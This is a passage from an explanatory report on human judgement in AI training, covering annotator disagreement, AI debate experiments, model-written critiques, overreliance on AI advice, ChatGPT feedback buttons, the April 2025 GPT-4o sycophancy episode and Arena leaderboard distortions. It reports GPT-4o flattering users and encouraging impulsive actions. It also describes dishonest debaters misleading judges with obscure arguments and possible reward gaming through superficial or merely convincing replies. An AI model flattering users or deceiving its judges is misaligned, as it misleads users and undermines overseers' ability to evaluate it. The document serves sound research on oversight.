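before the researchers scale the total. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 is worth 10 points. One that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 is also worth 10 points, because nobody else saw it. If eight people rate a criterion at 8 and another eight rate it at −8, it is worth nothing. The formula thus gives a lone enthusiast considerable weight but ignores an evenly divided crowd. The separate ratings remain in the published data for anyone who prefers another formula.

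To test the scores, the researchers showed new replies to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the order of replies in the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Like an average, the scores therefore predicted the group's preferences better than those of individuals.

OpenAI used CoVal to compare models in its GPT-5 family but did not report training any of them on it. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, and warn that a chatbot trained to score higher on it might write long replies that address the criteria only superficially.

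Gordon, by then at MIT, also worked on *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which moved further away from ranking. Its system breaks a question into a series of decisions about what to assume or value, and each combination of choices leads to a different answer. An annotator can change a decision and see how the answer changes. In the part of the study on AI training, participants ranked or rated four answers to a controversial or risky request and described in writing how a chatbot should respond. They then annotated the decisions and paths in the new system and wrote the description again.

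Participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. The study had 15 participants across three kinds of task, with about five doing annotation, so it can only suggest that the approach is worth testing. Everyone used the ordinary method first, so their second descriptions might have been more considered with any tool. The researchers did not train a reward model on the results.

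### What an annotator's answer is for

Whether to keep disagreement among annotators depends on why they were consulted. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, the first of which is to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In this role, an annotator who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly fits this description, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

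The second role is to give evidence. If the question is whether a chatbot stated the right dose of a medicine, a majority vote is again reasonable. If each of 15 annotators independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79% of the time, and preserving the minority's answers would mostly preserve errors. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the goal is to measure how opinion splits, so Coyne recommends recording the percentage. He also advises against judging such data by the agreement rate, because people who represent different views should disagree.

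In the third role, annotators have authority because of whom they represent. Coyne suggests this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won an election. He would require the annotators to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company to accept their decision even when it disagrees.

Few of these projects meet both conditions. Coyne classifies Jury Learning as authority, but its annotators had only rated comments, and the developer chooses which of them are on the jury and can change it if she dislikes the verdict. OpenAI's survey gave participants input into the Model Spec, but the company's reviewers made the final decisions, so by Coyne's criteria the participants were supplying evidence. Collective Constitutional AI came closer because the researchers trained a model on the public's principles, but that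 model remained an experiment.

The wording of a question should match the annotator's role. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extending the designers' judgement, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence about the community, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for authority. The same annotator could answer yes to the second question and no to the third. In practice, annotators are often asked only whether a reply is harmful, so they have to guess which of these questions they are answering. Coyne suspects this partly explains the low agreement rates but has not tested it.

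### The case for majority labels

Arguments for preserving annotator disagreement can obscure the practical advantages of majority labels, such as lower cost. Dumitrache and colleagues paid 15 workers five cents each to label each medical sentence. This cost a third less than their experts, but a laboratory that collects one label per item could cover 15 times as many items for the same money. Jury Learning needs fewer labels per item but requires personal information about every annotator, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone might extract private details such as sexual orientation from the data or the model.

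Majority labels also filter out careless answers, which may account for some of the disagreement. A system that preserves every answer has to distinguish a considered minority view from a random click, which is difficult when each person has answered only a few questions. Some decisions also require a single answer. A moderator either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a company that applies one standard to everyone can at least treat similar cases alike. OpenAI has suggested that it could offer several defaults for people with different values. This would ease the problem for chatbots, but someone would still have to decide which differences to allow.

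The strongest argument against public input is that it can weaken accountability. If a company writes a standard, trains annotators to apply it and overrules those who don't, the company is clearly to blame when the chatbot causes harm. A company that says it followed the public can shift some of that blame while still choosing the participants, the questions and the formula that combines the answers. Coyne calls this responsibility laundering, and Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position. They propose that organisations publish the composition of any jury they use, so that people can object to it. A company that uses majority labels could similarly publish who its annotators were and what it told them.

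## Giving human judges help: debates, critiques and evidence

Majority votes and representative samples are of little use if annotators cannot tell whether a reply is correct. OpenAI and DeepMind therefore tried giving annotators help before they judged a reply, such as a debate, quotations from sources or a critique written by a model. This help can mislead, because it often comes from the same kind of system that wrote the reply.

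### People in place of models

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI researchers were neglecting the human side of training on human judgements. They expected the way a question is asked to interact with people's biases, and so to make their answers better or worse. Asking which of two replies is better mostly draws on quick, intuitive judgement, while asking which is better given a particular argument may prompt more careful thought. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the paper, mentions evidence that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally".

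Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents argue for different answers, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport herself, but she can weigh both points.

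Debate works only if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones. If the judge accepts whatever confirms her beliefs, the agents will learn to exploit that. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would help judges above some level of ability and make weaker judges worse. They did not know whether most people are above that level, and thought only experiments could settle the question.

Language models could not yet hold such debates, so the researchers proposed that people play the debaters. They called this a variant of HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system that does not exist yet, so that researchers can watch how others use it. In their variant, the judges would know that the debaters were human.

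In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater told the truth and the other lied, and both drew rectangles to show where an ear or a wall was supposed to be. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that could not be a lie. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of the result because a judge could expose a human liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and that trick might not work on an AI.

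They also had experts debate theoretical computer science before judges who did not know the subject. In one debate, even the judge who was present throughout picked the liar, because he or she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Two debates are too few to show that interruptions help, but they persuaded Irving and Askell that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

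### What human debaters taught OpenAI

OpenAI planned to hire social scientists, and several of its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford. In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang (who later led the InstructGPT paper) began a longer series of human debates, which Barnes and Christiano continued in 2020. The debates used problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

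At first the team showed transcripts to Mechanical Turk workers and compared their verdicts with those of people who had seen less. It abandoned this partly because workers rushed the task, a problem crowdsourcing researchers had described in 2008. But clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate did not reliably find the right answer either, so the team concluded that it had to change the rules.

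The argument for debate is that it can narrow down a disagreement. Suppose a debater claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in a certain result. The opponent asks for the state at the halfway point, challenges the half that contains the error, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge can check it without following the rest. This works only if both debaters make precise claims and the honest one knows which half is wrong.

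Dishonest debaters found ways around both requirements, and the team changed the rules in response:

| What the dishonest debater did | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions, or pretended not to understand them | Each new round deals with one claim and one objection to it, and the last round decides the debate |
| Broke the problem down in a misleading way before the opponent could speak | Both sides argue at the same time, then both raise objections |
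| Used a vague term and later picked the meaning that suited the moment | Either side can cross-examine the other and quote the answers |
| Built a long argument with an error that the opponent could not locate | The team found no solution |

A simple example shows how cross-examination works. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four. He argues that three lie between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two lie between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). He has counted 5 twice, but he can defend each count on its own. Under cross-examination, he has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. If it does, the ranges overlap and he can't add the two counts to get the total.

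The team illustrated the unsolved problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater who claims that the number has no prime factors can choose a number X and say that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a similarly obscure argument for every physics question they had studied. A judge could not distinguish such an argument from an honest one that was also long and hard to check.

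These findings come from a small group of researchers and contractors who were looking for ways to make their own rules fail, so the findings do not show how often ordinary judges would go wrong. But they exposed faults in the design before language models were good enough to take part, which is the purpose of a Wizard of Oz study.

### Human judges and AI debaters

Later experiments measured how often judges were right. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the experiments, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues (2023) reported that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74%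 of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancies to consultants who obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In another study, debates consistently helped AI judges only when the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

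Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person answered one question, read three short arguments from each side and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

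The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than it appears from these figures. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With around 100 people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Judges who guessed at random would have been right 50% of the time.

Combining the verdicts of small groups helped more. A simple vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident judges was right 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample.

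Results varied between AI judges given the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Researchers often replace human judges with AI models to save time and money, and these results are a reason not to assume that findings from AI judges apply to people.

### Quoted sources

A quotation gives a judge something she can check, whereas a debate requires her to follow an argument. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages that supported its answers. They required these references to make accuracy easier to judge, since annotators could check whether the passages supported an answer instead of researching every claim themselves.

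Annotators preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browsing tool 56% of the time, and to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. These figures measure the quality of the answers. Measuring how much the references improved the annotators' judgement would require other annotators to judge the same answers without them. The researchers also worried that a model might learn to pick passages that annotators found convincing instead of a fair sample of the evidence.

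*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that quoted its sources word for word. Annotators judged separately whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of another set that needed longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, the figures for the remaining questions rose to 90% and 80%.

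The two questions were useful because a sensible answer can come with an irrelevant quotation. However, an answer can pass both tests and still be false. If a web page repeats a popular myth, a model can quote it accurately, and the annotator sees a plausible, supported answer. Menick and colleagues found this weakness when they tried questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, which showed annotators similar excerpts, later had the same problem.

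### Critiques written by a model

Quotations that support a reply do little to reveal its faults. OpenAI's summarization researchers suggested in 2019 that annotators say what was wrong with a summary instead of only choosing the best one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had a model write these critiques. Annotators who saw them found about 50% more flaws in summaries than those who did not. The critiques helped both with ordinary mistakes and with summaries that people had written to mislead.

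Finding more flaws does not necessarily help an annotator choose the better of two summaries. She might give too much weight to a small fault because a critique pointed it out, or overlook a serious one that the critique missed.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. To get training data, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just found it in a review. They used RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to write such reviews. For naturally occurring bugs, annotators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that annotators had rated flawless.

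CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was filtering out false alarms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) count this as a mixed result in *Human-AI Complementarity*, because the critic did better than individual people but the team did no better than the critic alone.

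### When people follow bad advice

HCI researchers had already studied whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They call this complementarity, as do Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026). In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that many earlier studies had used an AI that was more accurate than people. People could then improve just by agreeing with the AI, so the studies could not show that explanations had helped them judge its advice.

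Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. People classified reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, using AI advice that sometimes included an explanation. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting an AI's wrong advice is called overreliance.

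In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to reduce overreliance on AI advice by making people think before they relied on it. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its labelling screen by asking annotators which they liked best might therefore end up with more overreliance.

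Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams lost performance on decisions, which include most labelling tasks, and gained on creative work. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for rater assistance, which is most valuable where AI systems have overtaken the annotators.

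In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) applied this concern to the supervision of language models. They argued that many debate experiments are unrealistic because the single adviser is wrong half the time. An annotator who believes that a model is usually right has a stronger reason to defer to it. In one study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually, but not always, correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

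Reading both sides didn't help overall, although it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In another study, people researched the model's answers online, some with its guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were incorrect, so looking things up doesn't reliably prevent overreliance.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people talking to a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. They may have succeeded by answering on their own when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they did not. This strategy can raise accuracy even if people cannot spot the chatbot's mistakes, but its benefit shrinks as fewer questions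 remain that annotators can answer and models cannot.

### DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

Irving moved to DeepMind, where he and Jonathan Uesato led the early research of a rater-assistance team. The team included Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist who said in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that she had studied how people learn to exploit loopholes. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described the team's approach in a December 2024 post. The paper that followed contains the most detailed comparison of kinds of help for annotators.

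The task was to decide whether a single sentence from a reply by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. There were 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the correct answer for each. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for or against each claim.
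3. It selects quotations from the results.
4. It explains what they show about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

For every sentence, the researchers ran the program 50 times, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict as the program's confidence.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of several workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI therefore raises overall accuracy by

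(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested how to help people with the difficult sentences. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. The groups had 72 people on average, and nobody took part in more than one. The results for some of the groups show how much the choice of display matters:

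| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

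Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, even though the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Without the reasoning and verdicts, people had less guidance, but they could still use the quotations when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

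The debate format neither helped nor misled people. It was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and many people may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

Chance could explain part of the advantage of quotations. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would still be a roughly one in five chance that at least one would differ from the unaided group by as much as quotations did. But the pattern agrees with earlier work by Si and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieved passages led to less overreliance in fact-checking than a language model's explanations did.

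A larger follow-up gave more people the quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

By a third round, practice had raised the unaided accuracy of people from the same pool to 82.7% across all the sentences, from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly worse. A laboratory that tests an assistant with newcomers and then keeps using it for months could harm the judgement of annotators who no longer need it. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason.

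Shi suggests that future interfaces could use other models to summarise long outputs and mark possible problems. DeepMind's results suggest that such marks would need testing on cases where the models are wrong, because an average over all cases can hide the harm done in those. The researchers measured only people's verdicts and did not train a reward model or chatbot on them, so their evidence reaches only the second level of the ladder.

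### What the laboratories took from HCI

Jain and colleagues describe how AI can draw better reasoning from annotators as fundamentally an HCI problem. They cite Bansal, Buçinca and Vaccaro, and tested the central concern of that research by separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They also offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to people who got at least 80% of their answers right. Earlier HCI work had found that paying for accuracy reduced overreliance, but this bonus did not reduce overreliance on the AI's verdicts.

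Jain and colleagues did not test Buçinca's remedy of making people decide before they see advice. The assistant's output appeared in a blue box above the sentence, so people could read it before forming their own view. Jain and colleagues write that showing evidence without a verdict "successfully forces analytical engagement", but higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because people may have done better because they had no verdict to copy.

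Carro and colleagues asked for an answer before showing the debate, and Recchia and colleagues asked people for their estimates before they talked to the model. Both did this to measure how people changed their minds. Because everyone had to answer first, neither study can show whether answering first protected people from bad arguments.

DeepMind's result was also hard to promote inside the company. People and AI together did only modestly better than AI alone, which discouraged some members of the team. Jain thought there was more to find and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself. He left DeepMind in May 2026 and has since co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in funding and pledges. It plans to build judges that combine people and AI and to compare them publicly with judges that use only people or only AI.

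## Feedback buttons and public voting on chatbots

Since 2022, AI companies have also collected judgements from people who use their chatbots. These users get no training or pay, but they usually asked the question themselves and often know whether the answer helped. They click feedback buttons in products such as ChatGPT, or vote between two anonymous chatbots on Arena, a public website.

### The buttons under a ChatGPT reply

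When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it asked users to report harmful replies and ran a competition for written feedback, with prizes of $500 in credits for its services. The chat page also had quicker ways to respond. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recorded what these looked like in May 2023 and a year later:

| Feature | What the user does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
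| Thumbs | Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one reply |
| Comment window | Types an explanation and can tick boxes such as "harmful" | A reason |
| Question after a second attempt | Says whether the new reply is better, worse or the same | A comparison with the first reply |
| Two-reply prompt (seen in 2024) | Picks one of two replies side by side | A comparison |

By May 2024, a list of categories had replaced the text box that appeared after a thumbs-down. Anthropic and Google added similar features to their own chatbots.

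OpenAI used some of this feedback, users' reports of false replies, along with other labelled comparisons to train reward models for GPT-4. This training made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up, but because OpenAI combined the data, it is impossible to tell how much the users' reports contributed.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is harder to train on than a comparison because the Bradley-Terry formula needs two replies to the same question, and a thumb rates only one. A company could instead train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up, but that probability also depends on which users click. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply, and 900 are satisfied and 100 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 20% of the annoyed users click, the company receives 9 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, even though 90% of readers liked the reply. Paid annotation avoids this problem because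 annotators have to judge every item they are given.

### A survey of people who click

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, online forums and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. 76% said they had used the thumbs, 63% had compared a second attempt with the first, and 29% had written a comment. About half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. About a quarter of those who had written comments said they did so that often.

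The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, give feedback on their own use of the system or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11% of the comment writers had received any follow-up from the company.

The researchers then analysed the page using a theory of how an object's design makes some actions easy and others difficult. They concluded that the page encourages quick, frequent, individual feedback about performance and discourages discussion. Users cannot see one another's feedback there, respond as a group or change a rating after submitting it. They also have to use ChatGPT before they can comment on it, which excludes people who are affected by chatbots but do not use them. Cooper and Zafiroglu would like companies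 to discuss with the public what chatbots are for, rather than only asking people to rate or vote on chatbots' responses.

The page visibly has no place for discussion. The claim that its design steers people towards performance is less certain, because the survey did not compare ChatGPT with a different design. People may care more about wrong answers than about social effects, whatever the buttons look like. The respondents were also early adopters, over three-quarters of them under 35, and the researchers warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users.

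### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which by then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

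OpenAI explained the episode twice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He preferred the second, which he compared in *2nd May 2025* to a good report on a system outage.

The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its updates. Several reward signals score each reply on whether it is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the use of memory and more recent data.

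An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the result without any fault in the original one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or an agreeable one:

| | Main score | Thumbs score | Total with thumbs at half weight | Total with thumbs at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.15 | 2.3 |
| Agreeable reply | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.05 | 2.5 |

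The main score favours the candid reply in both cases, but at full weight the thumbs ratings give the agreeable reply a higher total score. Training then magnifies the gap between the replies. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of a joke about religion, the trained model would give the candid reply about 73% of the time in the first case and the agreeable reply about 88% of the time in the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or explained how it converts thumbs ratings into a score.

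### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. It had also given the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

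The company weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' unease and released the update because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check on this fault. According to OpenAI, such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something that did not show up in the trial's results.

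OpenAI blames thumbs data only in part. It thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI did not estimate how much each one contributed, which would have required training versions of the model with one change left out at a time.

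This evidence comes from a trained model, the fourth level of the ladder, but lacks a controlled comparison. The evidence makes it plausible that a feedback button can change a chatbot's behaviour for millions of people. It does not show that a better-worded button would have prevented the problem, since users may sincerely approve of flattery however the company asks.

OpenAI changed its practice afterwards, mainly in how it approves new models. It said it would:

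- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model
- let some users volunteer to test models earlier
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In the first statement it had also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in the second statement it described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

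### Voting between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. When the founders started the company, they said it would stay neutral between AI companies. A visitor to the site types a message and sees replies from two unnamed models. She votes for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both bad", and then the site reveals the models' names.

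Arena ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that engineers use to train reward models, but each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single reply. It uses a scale borrowed from chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

A chatbot rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The formula uses only the gap between ratings, so the ratings don't show whether two replies were both excellent or both terrible, even though voters have separate buttons for "tie" and "both bad".

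The method assumes that the recorded contests are a fair sample, that if model A beats model B and B beats model C, A would also beat C, and that a chain of contests connects every pair of models. It does not assume that voters are right. Visitors judge by their own standards, and nobody checks whether they have read both replies in full.

Changes to the site can alter the scores. In May 2025 LMArena launched a design that lets people continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then answer the next message, and both receive the winning reply as part of the conversation so far. The company's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compared scores based only on the first vote in each conversation with scores based on all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

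Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, so part of the effect may come from having to continue another model's conversation. People who keep talking may also ask different kinds of questions, and LMArena did not randomly assign people to long or short conversations. The effect is limited because about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation.

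### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters like long replies with headings and lists. A company can therefore climb the ranking by making its model write more, even if the content is no better. In August 2024 the research group that ran the site tried to separate the two, as it explains in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + style coefficients × differences in style)

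The four style features are length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales to make the features comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra words matter more in a short reply. The difference is 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500. (The site actually counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

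Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A model whose replies were one unit longer on the rescaled measure would therefore win about 56% of the votes against an equally strong opponent. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because replies with lists tend to be long.

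The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The researchers acknowledged that their analysis was observational. A reply that explains its reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right, so the correction may wrongly treat some of that quality as style. They hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths or without formatting. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive.

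All these corrections adjust the ranking after people vote and do not change what voters see on the screen. A reward model trained on the original votes still learns the preference for length unless its developers also correct for it.

### The dispute over private testing

AI companies can test unreleased models on the site under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this had distorted the ranking, because a company could publish the score of its best variant and keep the others private. The paper combined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025.

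Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical, because each score contains random error. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap could easily be due to chance. That is true, but publishing only the highest-scoring copy turns such chance gaps into inflated scores. If the margins, about 21 points either way, are the usual 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21. The advantage shrinks as new votes arrive after the release, and roughly halves once there are as many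 new votes as old ones.

The two sides' own estimates of the gain are further apart. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain depends heavily on whether the variants really differ. Arena also argued that it is good to help a company find its best model, though this testing selects the model that is best at winning Arena votes.

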